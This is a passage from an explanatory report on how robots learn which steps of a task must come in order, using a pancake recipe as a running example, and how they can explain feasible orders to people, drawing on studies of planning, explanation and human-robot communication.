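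Nobody yet knows how often these errors occur. The short paper reports no experiment, gives no rule for combining the trajectories into a graph, and leaves tests with robots and people to future work. The best evidence comes from other studies that tested parts of the same task.

*MATEO* comes close to testing the fifth stage. Crowdworkers drew dependency graphs for 300 Italian recipes with about 16 steps each. Roccabruna and colleagues then showed six models pairs of steps and asked whether one had to come before the other. An answer counted as correct only if the model stayed consistent when they swapped the two steps. GPT-5.1 had an accuracy of 0.29 when given only the questions, with text and pictures of the steps. It reached 0.74 when told to reason about what each step needs and produces, and then to review its answer. The researchers could afford to test GPT-5.1 on only a fifth of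 the test recipes, and newer models may do better.

Without instructions, the models predicted dependencies too often. Lal, Cohen and colleagues (2024) had found the same bias in earlier models in *CaT-BENCH*, and suggested that the models were treating the order of steps in a recipe as a sign of dependence. A re-check has to catch this mistake. Asking a model to review its own reasoning may not be enough. In the *MATEO* test, GPT-5.1 kept 98.5% of its answers, although the few changes it made were improvements. The fifth stage uses a new question about each arrow, which could work better than a general request to reflect.

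Errors on individual pairs also add up. The pancake recipe has 15 pairs of actions. If a model got each pair right with probability 0.74, and its errors were independent, it would get all 15 right about 1% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, and pancakes are simpler than most of those recipes, but accuracy on pairs can greatly overstate how reliable a model's graphs would be.

### Learning the graph from demonstrations

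A robot can also watch people do the task, but it may mistake a habit for a requirement. For this reason, *The N-Body Problem* (2025), which studies how to run tasks from a single person's video in parallel, could not rely on the recorded order of recipe steps. It instead labels 204 dependencies by hand across 56 recipes.

Seminara, Farinella and Furnari (2025), in *Task Graph Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Procedural Activity Understanding in Egocentric Videos*, look for the graph that makes the recorded sequences most probable. In the simplest version of their calculation, a person picks at random among the actions whose preconditions are met. Under the correct pancake graph, the sequence from the opening scene has a probability of

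1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 × 1 = 1/48.

The correct graph allows four actions at the start, three after the eggs, and so on. A graph that forces exactly this sequence gives it a probability of 1, so a single demonstration is 48 times more probable under the wrong graph than under the correct one. A second demonstration that starts with flour has a probability of zero under the wrong graph, which rules that graph out. The method therefore needs demonstrations from people who do the task in different orders.

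To search efficiently, the researchers give each possible arrow a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights step by step to make the recordings more probable. They then discard arrows with low weights, break any loops, and remove arrows that the others make redundant.

They compared their graphs with correct ones on three sets of videos, mostly of cooking. They also had Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, write graphs from descriptions of the steps, without seeing any sequences. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of correct arrows that the method found.

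| Method | CaptainCook4D | EgoPER | EgoProceL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, step descriptions only | 54.9 | 50.6 | 58.7 |
| Counting which steps occur together in demonstrations | 60.2 | 80.8 | 49.5 |
| Seminara and colleagues' best method | 87.8 | 91.0 | 72.3 |

In the pancake paper, Paster Shainkopf and Mirsky favour language models partly because methods based on demonstrations need labelled data and often fail on new tasks. But only about half of the arrows the language model proposed in the first two sets were correct, which is a problem for their argument. The comparison did not let the model re-check the arrows one by one, so it doesn't show how well the five-stage program would do.

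Learning from demonstrations also had an advantage in those two sets, because the participants had followed sequences drawn from the correct graphs. For EgoProceL, ten annotators worked out the preconditions using a questionnaire, without seeing the videos, and the method's lead over the language model shrank to 13.6 points. Demonstrations in ordinary households are probably more like those in EgoProceL. Seminara and colleagues also found that their method sometimes inferred preconditions that didn't exist, which they attribute to people mostly doing tasks in the most common way.

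Röfer, Stepanova and Valada (2026), in *TaPeR*, try to manage with two to seven demonstrations. If one step came before another in k of n demonstrations, the program calculates the probability that this order is the prevailing one:

T = 1 − I(1 + k, 1 + n − k),

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function evaluated at ½. If eggs go before flour both times in two demonstrations, T is 0.875. After seven out of seven, it is 0.996. But someone who always starts with eggs out of habit produces the same numbers as a real requirement.

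The program therefore also checks whether the two steps are physically linked, either because they handle the same object or because one step moves something that determines where the other puts its object, as a plate determines where the cutlery goes. If it finds no such link, it sharply reduces the probability of a constraint.

On eight new tasks of up to 14 steps, the program reached an F1 score of 0.95 out of 1, provided that it had correctly matched events across demonstrations. When the researchers picked demonstrations with similar orders, it still reached 0.92, while an older rule, which treats an order as necessary until one demonstration breaks it, fell to 0.82. But the older rule outperformed the program when given more than three varied demonstrations, so it might be enough for a robot in a family where everyone cooks differently.

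The researchers also had a real robot carry out several orders from the learned graphs, such as taking a cube to three "shops" in any sequence. Because their program works from the positions of objects, it could easily miss the link between heating and pouring in the pancake kitchen, where switching on the hob doesn't move the pan.

### An extra arrow and a missing one

Suppose the robot's graph contains an unnecessary arrow from flour to eggs. The arrow rules out 15 of the 30 feasible orders, including the plan from the opening scene. The robot waits for flour when it could be cracking eggs, and it may correct a person who starts with the eggs. If the person also believes flour must come first, the two will agree, the pancakes will still turn out fine, and neither will discover the mistake.

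Now suppose the graph has no invented arrow but lacks the one from heating to pouring. It allows 36 orders, and in six of them the robot pours the batter into a cold pan. A robot that picked one of the 36 at random would do this one time in six.

The usual score, F1, ranks these errors the wrong way round, giving a higher score to the graph that ruins breakfast by allowing a cold pan. With the invented arrow in place, the arrow from flour to whisking becomes redundant, and a program like Seminara and colleagues' removes it before scoring. That graph then has four correct arrows, one wrong and one missing, for an F1 of 0.80. The graph that allows a cold pan has four correct arrows and one missing, for an F1 of 0.89.

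Automatic checks catch only some errors. For *ProAct* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that offer help unprompted, GPT-4o proposed one dependency at a time, and a program tested each graph for loops and isolated actions. That test would catch the missing arrow here, because heating the pan would be isolated, but not the flour rule, which creates neither a loop nor an isolated action. People then reviewed every graph by hand. *Multi-Agent Procedural Graph Extraction with Structural and Logical Refinement* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a language-model agent that compares the graph with the source text. This agent could still miss the flour rule, because few recipe writers mention that the order of the ingredients doesn't matter.

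How a system handles uncertain dependencies also matters. The annotators for *The N-Body Problem* left out any dependency they doubted. *RegulAR* treats actions within one step of the instructions as unordered unless the text specifies otherwise. If that step is "Heat the pan and pour in the batter", this default could omit the most important dependency, that the pan must be heated before the batter is poured.

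If the robot can't undo an action, such as pouring, the safer default is to keep a doubtful constraint until someone has checked it. The labels from the first stage of Paster Shainkopf and Mirsky's program would help identify these actions, because they record which actions are reversible. If a doubtful constraint, such as adding flour before eggs, would only slow the robot down, the robot can ask about it. Röfer and colleagues suggest having their program ask people about the parts of a graph that it rates as unlikely.

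## Telling a person which orders are possible and why

If the robot answered "Why did you start with the eggs?" by reading out every order that its graph of the pancake recipe allows, the person would have to listen to 180 instructions (30 orders of six actions each) and then find the pattern themselves. Paster Shainkopf and Mirsky raise this difficulty with listing every permutation. The kitchen counts in this section are this report's own calculations.

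Reading out the graph's five arrows would be quicker, but the person already knows that whisking comes before pouring and probably knows most of the rest. The robot only needs to tell them the part they have wrong, which it can look for by comparing M_R with M̂_H.

Let R be the set of pairs "x before y" that the task requires according to M_R, and let B be the set of pairs that the person believes it requires, according to M̂_H. The robot should tell the person about any constraint that is in R but not in B, and explain that any constraint in B but not in R isn't required.

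| What the person believes | Orders they foresee | Orders that work | What the robot should say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour, sugar and eggs go in in that sequence | 5 | 5 | "Those three can go in any order." |
| The pan doesn't have to be hot before pouring | 36 | 30 | "The pan has to be hot before you pour." |
| Both of these | 6 | 5 | Both sentences |

Someone who thinks the three steps must follow a fixed sequence expects only five orders, one for each point at which the pan could be heated. Telling them "Those three can go in any order" adds the other 25. Someone who doesn't know the pan must be hot before the batter goes in expects six extra orders, all of which put batter in a cold pan, and telling them how flexible the recipe is wouldn't help.

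This rule applies model reconciliation to the order of steps. The extension seems natural, but it is still an inference, because participants in the user studies described earlier corrected maps rather than step orders.

The robot can withdraw less when it is explaining one plan than when it is explaining all the orders. In the opening scene, it adds eggs, then flour, then sugar. Saying "The eggs can go in before the other two" is enough to make that plan look possible to someone who believes in the fixed sequence. But they still think flour comes before sugar, so they now think 15 orders are possible and will be surprised again when the robot starts with the sugar next Sunday. Saying "Any order" instead would prevent this and take no longer.

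### Constraints without an arrow

R and B have to include constraints that follow from others. For example, adding flour comes before whisking and whisking comes before pouring, so adding flour comes before pouring, even though no arrow joins those two actions.

If the robot compares only the arrows, it can tell a person something they already believe. For the person who believes in the fixed sequence, it has stored arrows from flour to sugar, sugar to eggs and eggs to whisking. Its own graph has an arrow from each ingredient to whisking. The arrows from flour and sugar to whisking are missing from the stored graph, so the robot tells the person that both have to go in before whisking.

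It also withdraws the arrows from flour to sugar and from sugar to eggs, but leaves out flour and eggs, because that pair had no arrow of its own. The belief about that pair may matter most, because the person learned to make a well in the flour for the eggs and so has a separate reason to think flour comes first. After hearing both corrections, they still consider half of the 30 orders impossible, including the one the robot is carrying out. If the robot compares all the pairs, it finds three invented constraints and can withdraw them together in one sentence about "those three".

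Missing constraints are easier to fix, because a person can infer others from each new one they learn. Someone who knows that flour goes in before whisking, and then learns that whisking comes before pouring, can infer that flour goes in before pouring.

*A Logic-based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems* uses the same principle. It tests an explanation by what the person's updated knowledge implies, whether or not the sentences in that knowledge match the agent's.

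People don't always draw those implications. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) separates explanations that correct a person's model from ones that help the person reason, since a planner can compute far more than its user. This gap hardly matters in a plan with six actions, but in one with forty, the robot may need to state the consequence as well as the constraint behind it.

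### Which mistake does more harm

When a person takes over the cooking, their mistakes about order have the same effects as mistakes in the robot's graph. Following a constraint that doesn't exist usually just wastes time, but missing a real one can lead them to pour batter into a cold pan.

A missing constraint is also harder to discover. When the robot breaks a constraint that the person invented, the person asks why. But this person foresees 36 orders, including all 30 of the robot's, so they could watch it make pancakes for years without being surprised. They discover the mistake only when they do the pouring themselves. The robot therefore can't rely on the person to ask for an explanation.

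Like missing constraints, invented ones can cause problems, even when every order they allow works. Suppose the person believes that the pan goes on only after the whisking. The six orders this allows all work, but the robot heats the pan earlier in 24 of its 30 orders. A person who sees the robot still cracking eggs concludes that the hob is off and puts a hand on it.

The argument was wrong because it covered only how the person might carry out the recipe. People also use their beliefs about order to judge what hasn't happened yet. An invented constraint can reasonably be treated as the smaller problem when the steps involve only flour and eggs. When they involve heat, blades or a moving arm, the robot has to correct both invented constraints and missed ones. Even then, telling the person "The pan is already hot" protects them better than explaining the order of steps.

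### Three meanings of "possible orders"

A robot that talks about "possible orders" could be describing the recipe, its own intentions or its guess about the person, so it needs a different sentence for each.

| Meaning | In the kitchen | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| What the task permits | 30 orders | "Flour, sugar and eggs can go in in any order." |
| What the robot is willing to do | 12 orders, if its designer forbids it to heat the pan until all the ingredients are in | "I'll heat the pan once everything is in the bowl." |
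| What the robot thinks the person may do next | After the eggs, probably add flour or sugar | "I think you're about to add the flour or the sugar." |

If the robot says "The pan has to wait until everything is in the bowl", it presents its designer's precaution as part of the recipe. The person then learns a false rule about the hob, and could assume that a hot pan is cold when someone else is cooking. Starting the sentence with "I'll" avoids this, because it describes only what the robot plans to do.

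Paster Shainkopf and Mirsky write about permutations of "the user's plan" that the robot considers feasible, which combines what the task permits with what the person may do. These can differ because people make mistakes. A person who doesn't know about the hot pan may well pour too early. A robot that expects people to follow only feasible orders won't predict this, so it has to base its predictions on an estimate of what the person believes about the task.

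The person may also care about some orders more than others. *Partially Ordered Top-Quality Planning* (2024) gives the example of a production problem in which the user wants certain products to have priority. In a transport problem, though, the order of the drives may not matter to anyone. If the person wants the whisking done early, the robot should choose only from orders that put it early, but it shouldn't present that preference as a requirement of the recipe.

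### Why one action has to come before another

A person told that the pan has to be hot before they pour may still want to know why. *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users* (Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues, 2012) describes a program that answers such questions by constructing a proof from the plan.

Their proofs rely on causal links. A causal link records that one action makes a fact true and a later action needs it. Heating the pan, for example, supplies pouring with the fact "pan hot". If s supplies fact p to s′, and both are simple actions, then s has to come first:

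CR(s, p, s′) ⇒ s < s′.

CR stands for "causal relation". To explain why flour goes in before pouring, the program would chain two of these links:

1. Adding flour puts flour in the bowl, and whisking needs it there, so adding flour comes before whisking.
2. Whisking makes the batter, and pouring needs batter, so whisking comes before pouring.
3. Adding flour therefore comes before pouring.

The program can also explain constraints that stop one action from undoing another's work. For example, the robot shouldn't rinse the bowl between adding the flour and whisking. Planning researchers call the rinse a threat to the causal link between those two steps. The planner can remove the threat by placing the rinse before the flour is added (demotion) or after the whisking (promotion). Seegebarth and colleagues' program records these decisions and can use them as reasons, so the robot could say, "I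 rinsed the bowl first because doing it later would have washed out the flour."

That sentence is true, but "The bowl has to be rinsed before the flour goes in" would be too strong, since rinsing it after pouring also works. The proof shows that the constraint is necessary in this plan, but another plan might not need it. Seegebarth and colleagues likewise call a step necessary if removing it would make the plan fail, even if a different plan could reach the goal without it.

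The program finds no causal link or threat that requires adding the eggs before the flour, so it cannot prove that this order is necessary. *User-Centered Planning*, by Bercher, Höller and colleagues, describes a system that handles this case. If the plan requires an order, the system gives a proof. If the system merely chose the order, it can tell the user so and offer to change it. The right answer to "why?" in the opening scene is therefore "No special reason. Those three can go in any order."

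To give that answer, the robot has to identify which parts of its sequence were choices. The Ulm planner in these studies produces causal links and a partial order as it works. Other planners, like the one in the opening scene, return only a sequence of steps, but Seegebarth and colleagues point out that a program can work out the causal links afterwards.

#### Choosing among the proofs

Most steps have more than one explanation. In their only experiment, Seegebarth and colleagues had a program explain why each of 47 steps belonged in a plan for helping someone with everyday tasks, and gave it two seconds per step. It found 961 explanations per step on average and as many as 8,147 for one step. For 37 of the steps, it found every explanation, so speed is not the obstacle. The researchers left it to future studies to find out which explanation people prefer.

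The robot could use M̂_H to help make the choice, leaving out links that the person already believes in and keeping the one they are missing. Seegebarth and colleagues similarly propose skipping steps that the user can fill in from their own knowledge, though they note that a shortened explanation is no longer a complete proof.

They also shorten explanations by using broader tasks, such as "make the batter" for adding the ingredients and whisking. This needs care because broad tasks can overlap in time. In one of their examples, someone opens a phone's photo album to show a picture, finds nothing suitable, and takes a new photo before going back to choose it. Taking the photo happens after "show a picture" begins and before it ends.

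In the kitchen, the summary "First we make the batter, then we cook" is false if cooking includes heating the pan. The batter has to be ready before the cooking ends, but the pan can go on long before the batter is ready. A person who believes the summary will think the hob is off while the robot is whisking, which is how they got burned earlier.

Bercher and colleagues use templates to turn the finished proof into text. For heating the pan, their template would produce something like "This provides that the pan is hot, needed to pour the batter." The wording is stiff but accurate. Ulm University's *PANDA Explanation*, a program based on the 2012 method, can answer questions in English or German about why one action has to come before another.

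### Committing to an order or leaving it open

Telling a person that the steps can happen in any order corrects their model but makes the robot harder to predict. A person who believed the sequence was fixed expected the robot to start with the flour or the pan. After the correction, they cannot tell which of four actions comes next. This uncertainty is worse than being wrong about the recipe if they are about to reach into the bowl.

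The robot can solve this by announcing some of its plan:

| Announcement | Orders left |
|---|---|
| "Those three can go in any order" | 30 |
| "I'll start with the eggs" | 8 |
| "Eggs, then flour" | 3 |
| "Eggs, then flour, then sugar" | 2 |

Most of the reduction comes from the first few words. However, the robot still needs to correct any mistaken belief about the order. Someone who thinks the flour has to go in first will hear "I'll start with the eggs" and think the robot is making a mistake. Saying "Those three can go in any order, so I'll start with the eggs" corrects that belief and tells the person what the robot will do first.

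The more of its plan a robot announces, the less freely it can change the plan later. If it has announced eggs, flour and sugar in that order and the flour turns out to be in the car, it has to wait or go back on what it said. So it makes sense for the robot to commit only as far ahead as the person needs. Someone who wants to use the bowl needs to know the robot's next action, but seldom the four after it.

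#### Picking an order that seems natural

The robot still has to choose among the feasible orders. Bercher, Höller and colleagues describe three general strategies: keep actions that involve the same objects together, keep actions that belong to the same larger task together, or put each action as close as possible to the one that needs its result. They offer these as starting points that a designer could adapt to the user and situation.

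The third strategy is to count how many steps after each action its result is needed, add up the counts, and choose an order with the lowest total. In the pancake kitchen, the total is 9 if the robot heats the pan just before pouring and 12 if it heats the pan at any other time. The strategy therefore recommends whisking, then heating, then pouring, as the robot did in the opening scene. All six orders of flour, sugar and eggs have the same total, but the robot can use M̂_H to break the tie. If the person expects flour first and the flour is within reach, the robot can start with it and avoid the conversation.

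In *Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain* (2014), Bercher, Biundo and colleagues used a simpler version for an assistant that helps people connect a home theatre. At each point, the assistant finds the steps whose predecessors are finished and prefers one that continues what the user was just doing. If the last step helped carry the video signal from the satellite receiver to the television, the assistant looks for another step that does the same. Any feasible order would work, but this preference spares the user from jumping between cables.

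#### When to offer the choice

The robot should commit to one order when the person has to plan around its next action, for instance because both of them need the bowl, or because it is about to switch on the hob. If several orders suit the robot equally well and the person has a reason to care, it should offer the choice: "Shall I whisk now, or wait until you're off the phone?" When the order doesn't matter to anyone, the robot can carry on.

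Paster Shainkopf and Mirsky begin their paper with the example of a colleague who brings someone coffee and two packets of sugar, explaining that they weren't sure how much the person takes. The colleague doesn't ask in advance or decide for the person. A kitchen robot can sometimes do the same. For example, it could crack the eggs, put the flour and sugar next to the bowl and let the person add whichever they like.

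Dividing the work also reduces what the robot has to say about order. If the person looks after the pan and the robot does everything else, the only constraint between their jobs is that the pan must be hot before the robot pours. The robot only needs to say, "Have the pan hot by the time I've finished whisking," and the person can choose when to start heating it. The robot doesn't need to explain the order of the ingredients unless it expects the person to object.

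### What trials with people have covered

The advice above on choosing constraints, wording them and deciding when to commit is inferred from the structure of plans. Two trials of assistants developed at Ulm tested related questions, but neither measured whether people understood an order of steps.

In the home-theatre trial of 2014, 59 participants connected a satellite receiver, a Blu-ray player, an amplifier and a television, following instructions on a fixed slide show that looked like an interactive assistant. Thirty of them also received two explanations of why a step was in the plan, such as how a cable helped carry the video signal to the television. Bercher and colleagues expected these participants to be more confident that they had connected everything properly, but their average confidence was slightly lower, at 4.50 out of 5 against 4.66 for the others. The difference wasn't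 significant.

This is weak evidence against explaining a plan. Participants' confidence was already near the top of the scale, so it had little room to rise, and some people were certain of success even though they had forgotten a cable. The explanations also came unprompted, in a synthetic voice that most participants complained about. They justified why a step was included, so the result is of little use for judging explanations of order.

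In the later trial, reported in *New Developments for ROBERT* (Behnke, Bercher and colleagues, 2020), 32 beginners built a key rack with help from ROBERT, an assistant for home-improvement projects. The researchers asked them beforehand whether they preferred a handsaw or an electric jigsaw, then secretly had ROBERT suggest the other one. Participants could press a button to switch tools, and the planner adjusted the remaining steps, for instance by adding a step for inserting the battery.

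Of the 29 people in the main analysis, 19 switched. Two others, whom the researchers excluded, ignored the instructions and picked up the saw they liked. Participants rated the importance of being able to adapt the instructions at 4.24 out of 5, and those who had switched rated it significantly higher than those who hadn't. Those who switched also gave ROBERT a somewhat better overall rating, but that difference wasn't significant.

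The trial gives decent support to letting people change a plan when they have a preference. People would probably do so less often than they did in the trial, because the researchers had made sure that almost everyone started with the wrong saw. Participants were also lukewarm about having more such choices, with an average rating of 3.28 out of 5. People can have strong feelings about power tools, but few will care whether the eggs or the flour go in first, and a robot that asked every time would soon become tiresome.

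ROBERT can also handle requests about order, although the trial didn't include any. It translates each request into a formula in linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "this happens before that", and looks for a plan that satisfies it. If no plan satisfies all the requests so far, ROBERT drops them one at a time, oldest first, until it finds a plan that satisfies the rest. A kitchen robot that did this would need to tell the person which requests it had dropped, or they would go on expecting an order that the robot had abandoned.

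## Choosing what to say first and when to say it

Once the robot has worked out what to tell someone, it has to decide where to begin. The usual way to describe a plan is from the first step to the last. *PlanVerb* (Canal, Krivić and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that puts plans into ordinary sentences, adds the reasons that link the actions, and shortens the result by merging actions on the same objects. It might describe part of the pancake plan as "I add the eggs, flour and sugar to the bowl so that I can whisk them."

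This order suits someone who needs to know the next step. It is less useful to someone who has just walked in and wants to know what the robot is making, because many recipes could start with "I'll add the eggs."

In *Verbal explanations by collaborating robot teams*, Singh, Baranwal and colleagues (2020) have robots follow the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The right amount depends on what the listener could already have guessed.

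### Measuring what a statement adds

Persiani and Hellström measure this in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*. They first published the paper in 2022 at PAAMS, a conference on software agents, and posted it online in November 2025, so it predates most research on robots that explain themselves with language models.

In their method, M̂_H gives a probability to each goal and set of initial facts that the person might attribute to the robot, and to each plan that would follow from them. Plans with lower costs get higher probabilities. If b_R is the robot's actual goal and initial facts, and π_R is its actual plan, the mismatch between the robot's model and M̂_H is

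H = −log P(π_R | b_R) − log P(b_R),

using the probabilities in M̂_H. H is zero when the robot estimates that the person is certain of the right goal, facts and plan. The information gain of a statement o is the amount by which it lowers H:

IG(o) = log P(o | π_R) − log E[P(o | π)].

The first term measures how likely the statement is under the robot's real plan. The second measures its average likelihood across all the plans the person considers possible. A statement about an action that occurs only in the real plan therefore has the highest gain. A statement about an action that isn't in the real plan has a gain of minus infinity, so the program never picks it.

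Suppose the person thinks the robot is equally likely to be making pancakes, an omelette or waffles. Waffles need the same ingredients as pancakes, but go into a waffle iron instead of a pan. The table assumes that the robot is equally likely to mention an action in every plan that contains it. (The kitchen figures in this section are the author's own arithmetic.)

| Statement | Dishes it fits | Probability of pancakes | Gain in bits |
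|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll add the eggs" | All three | 0.33 | 0 |
| "I'll add the flour" | Pancakes, waffles | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| "I'll heat the pan" | Pancakes, omelette | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| "I'll add the flour and the sugar" | Pancakes, waffles | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| "I'll add the flour and heat the pan" | Pancakes | 1.00 | 1.58 |

Mentioning the sugar as well as the flour adds nothing, because both rule out the omelette. The program avoids such repetition by scoring combinations of actions. There are 15 ways to choose two of the six pancake actions, but about 30 million ways to choose ten from a plan of 30. A robot with a long plan would therefore need a way to avoid scoring every combination.

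The method can't settle the argument about the eggs, though, because it treats a statement as a set of actions, and all 30 feasible orders of the pancake plan contain the same six actions. Its M̂_H also can't represent a mistake about what an action requires, so the robot needs another way to find and correct the flour rule.

### What the warehouse study tested

Persiani and Hellström first compared three strategies on standard planning problems: naming actions in plan order, in reverse order, and by information gain. The information-gain strategy tended to start with actions that directly achieve part of the goal, which often come late in a plan. Reverse order did as well as information gain for the first 10% of the actions, and plan order was the least informative.

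They then tested the strategies on 10 people, using 12 scenarios on a screen. In each scenario, a robot in a warehouse had to pick up two coloured objects and leave by one of three doors, sometimes recharging on the way. Participants saw a map and a growing list of the robot's planned actions. After each new line, they chose one of three possible goals or said they didn't know.

The plans averaged 9.14 actions. After 20% of the plan, or about two actions, the share of correct predictions (the hit ratio) was 0.85 with the information-gain strategy. The hit ratio reached that level after half the plan with reverse order, and after almost all of it with plan order. Participants also recognised the goal at a significantly earlier step with the information-gain strategy than with plan order (p = 0.0014) or reverse order (p = 0.04).

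The gap is large, but ten people is a small sample, and nobody met a physical robot. The study also didn't compare the method with the obvious alternative of stating the goal. "I'm taking the red circle and the blue cube out through the bottom door" would have answered the question in one sentence. The method is more useful when the robot has no short name for its goal, or when the person knows the goal but not the facts behind the plan.

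The study measured goal recognition but not whether people understood the order of the steps. The paper is also inconsistent about that order. Its printed algorithm picks the most informative actions and then sorts them into plan order, but the informative list in the study's example is not in plan order. It starts with the red circle, although the robot picks up the blue cube first, and it mentions the exit before either room. Someone who read that list as a sequence would get the plan wrong.

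A robot can keep people from mistaking its goal for its next action by wording the two differently. For example, it can say, "I'm making pancakes, and I'll start with the eggs," which gives the goal first and then the next step.

### Putting corrections in a helpful order

When a robot has several facts to explain, hearing one too early can lead the listener to start making the wrong plan. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (Zhang and Zakershahrak, 2019) gives the example of Amy, who wants to go shopping. Her friend Monica tells her that the car is ready, then that the rain will stop soon, and finally that the shops are closed for a holiday. Amy has been planning a trip that she has to give up. If Monica had started with the holiday, Amy would have changed her plan once, and the other two facts would have helped her plan a visit to the park.

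Their method assumes that people revise their plan after every new fact. It looks for the order of facts that minimizes the total change between successive plans, measured by the difference in cost or by the number of edits needed to turn one plan into the next. It can also square each change, which favours several small revisions over one large one. A single change of 4 then counts as 16, while two changes of 2 together count as 8.

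The search for the squared version can miss the best order because it can overestimate the remaining total. Its estimate is half the square of the remaining change, which the paper claims is never too high. But when three changes of 1 remain, the estimate is 4.5 and the true total is 3.

Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020), in *Order Matters*, learned the order from people instead. Participants had to guide someone out of a damaged building by telling them about fires, power cuts and other changes, one at a time. A program worked out which features of an explanation best accounted for the orders people chose. It then matched 23 of 27 new responses. Changes to the listener's plan were among the features that mattered most.

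In a second task, new participants received the warnings and had to find their way out of a damaged nuclear plant. Their overall workload score was 41.93 with the learned order, 52.47 with a random order and 58.35 when the warnings went from the nearest danger to the farthest. The researchers report that the learned order's advantage was significant.

The evidence that people also performed better is weaker. With the learned order, 26 of 27 people found the right route, compared with 41 of 48 with the random order and 8 of 12 with the nearest-first order. The difference between the learned and random orders could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.25 on Fisher's exact test, by the author's calculation). The researchers also discarded 76 of the 163 responses, and the remaining groups were very uneven in size.

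### Explaining just before the surprising step

In online explanation, a robot explains its plan in parts, giving each part when it reaches the step that needs it, rather than explaining everything before it starts. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019), the robot finds the first step at which its plan departs from the one the person expects. Before that step, it gives the facts that remove the difference, updates M̂_H and looks for the next departure.

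Suppose the person believes the flour rule and thinks the pan is already hot. Before the first step, the robot says that the eggs can go in without flour under them. It then adds the eggs, flour and sugar and whisks in silence. Before the fifth step, it says that the pan is cold.

The researchers built three versions:

- **Matching everything so far.** A new fact must not make an earlier action look wrong.
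- **Matching the next action.** The robot ignores the past, on the assumption that a busy person won't reconsider it.
- **Matching any good plan.** The robot stays silent if its actions so far fit at least one of the best plans in the person's model.

The last version suits the kitchen because it allows for several equally good orders. The other two assume that the person has a single best plan in mind. If the simulated person happened to expect sugar first, starting with eggs would count as a departure, even if the real person had no preference.

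To test the idea, the researchers recruited 150 people online to supervise a simulated Mars rover while solving spatial puzzles. The instructions left out some facts, such as the rover's limited storage. Participants had to identify which of the rover's 30 actions were questionable. The researchers had inserted two random actions that should have been flagged, and they kept only the 94 people who caught both.

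| When the explanation came | Accuracy | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, before the plan | 0.80 | 7.3 |
| In pieces, at evenly spread times | 0.75 | 8.8 |
| In pieces, when needed (three versions) | 0.85–0.87 | 4.9–5.3 |

People also reported less mental workload when the pieces arrived as needed. The second row makes the result more convincing, because just splitting up the explanation made performance worse than giving it all at once. The three online versions did not differ significantly. The researchers excluded over a third of the participants for missing a random action, so the figures describe people who were paying attention.

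A robot shouldn't wait until the last moment to share some facts. If a pan is hot and the person thinks it's cold, none of the robot's own later steps would reveal the mistake. The robot has to warn the person before they touch it, regardless of its own plan.

### Speech, lights, gestures and projections

The robot also has to choose how to send the message. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) compares a strip of coloured lights on a wheeled robot with NAO, a small humanoid mounted on top, which spoke, gestured and turned its head. The researchers showed videos to 97 people and repeated the experiment with 139 visitors to a museum in Munich, where a hidden operator controlled the robot.

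| Message | Understood from NAO | Understood from lights |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for attention | 85% | 39% |
| Announcing a turn | 77% | 33% |
| Reporting an error | 91% | 77% |

For the turn, NAO looked and pointed left and said "Turning left." The lights swept along the strip like a car's indicator, but most people didn't recognise that signal on a robot. Red lights did much better for errors because people already associate red with errors. The paper concludes that the lights were equally effective for signalling the turn, but its test found a significant advantage for NAO.

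When an obstacle blocked the robot, more people recognised an error from the lights (77%) than from NAO (54%). But NAO had asked them to clear the way, and the questionnaire had no option for a blocked path, so someone who answered that the robot "tried to get attention" had arguably understood it. Without speech, only 28% chose "error".

The average score for correct interpretation across both systems was 0.65 online and 0.35 in the museum. The score fell more for the lights than for NAO. A designer who tests a signal only on video will probably overestimate how well it works in a noisy kitchen.

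Augmented reality can show people where things are in a room. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, had 30 people work with a robot dog in a mock search-and-rescue task. Half wore augmented-reality glasses that drew the robot's position and path into the room, and half had the same information on a phone map. When the researchers first paused the task, 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where the robot was relative to them, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones.

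The glasses did not help people predict the robot's next move, even though red arrows showed its path for the next 4.5 metres. The glasses also did not help people notice hazards, such as a remote-control car crossing their path. Eye tracking suggests this is because people who no longer had to look at a map focused on the graphics instead of the room.

Projection can also clarify what a robot is talking about. People who took tours with the robot in *ProjecTA* (2026) said that projected images made clear which part of an exhibit it meant, though a few found its pointing imprecise. *Mirror Skin* (2025) notes that noise interferes with speech, while poor lighting and obstacles interfere with projection.

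For the kitchen, these findings suggest the following choices:

| What the robot wants to convey | Suitable channel | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A fault | Red light plus a few words | "The hob isn't heating" |
| The next step | Short sentence with a gesture or glance | "Eggs next," pointing at the bowl |
| A route or place | Projected arrow or outline | An arrow on the floor towards the fridge |
| An ordering constraint | Speech or text | "The pan has to be hot before you pour" |
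| A reason | Speech or text, with a pointer to the object | "It's still cold," with a spot of light on the pan |

The last two rows are inferred from what the channels can express, since these trials tested only states, movements and locations. A robot can point at a pan, but it can't easily show by pointing that one step comes before another. Text has the advantage that someone who was busy can read it later.

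A language model can help with the wording, but there is little firm evidence about how people respond to such explanations from a robot in the same room. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 studies that combined language models with physical or realistically simulated robots, and describes the research as largely exploratory, with widely varying experiments and measures. The wheelchair-mounted arm described earlier answers questions with a language model, but its developers had not yet tested it with users. Until such tests exist, it is safer to use the planner to select the fact and the language model only to word it.

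### When to say nothing

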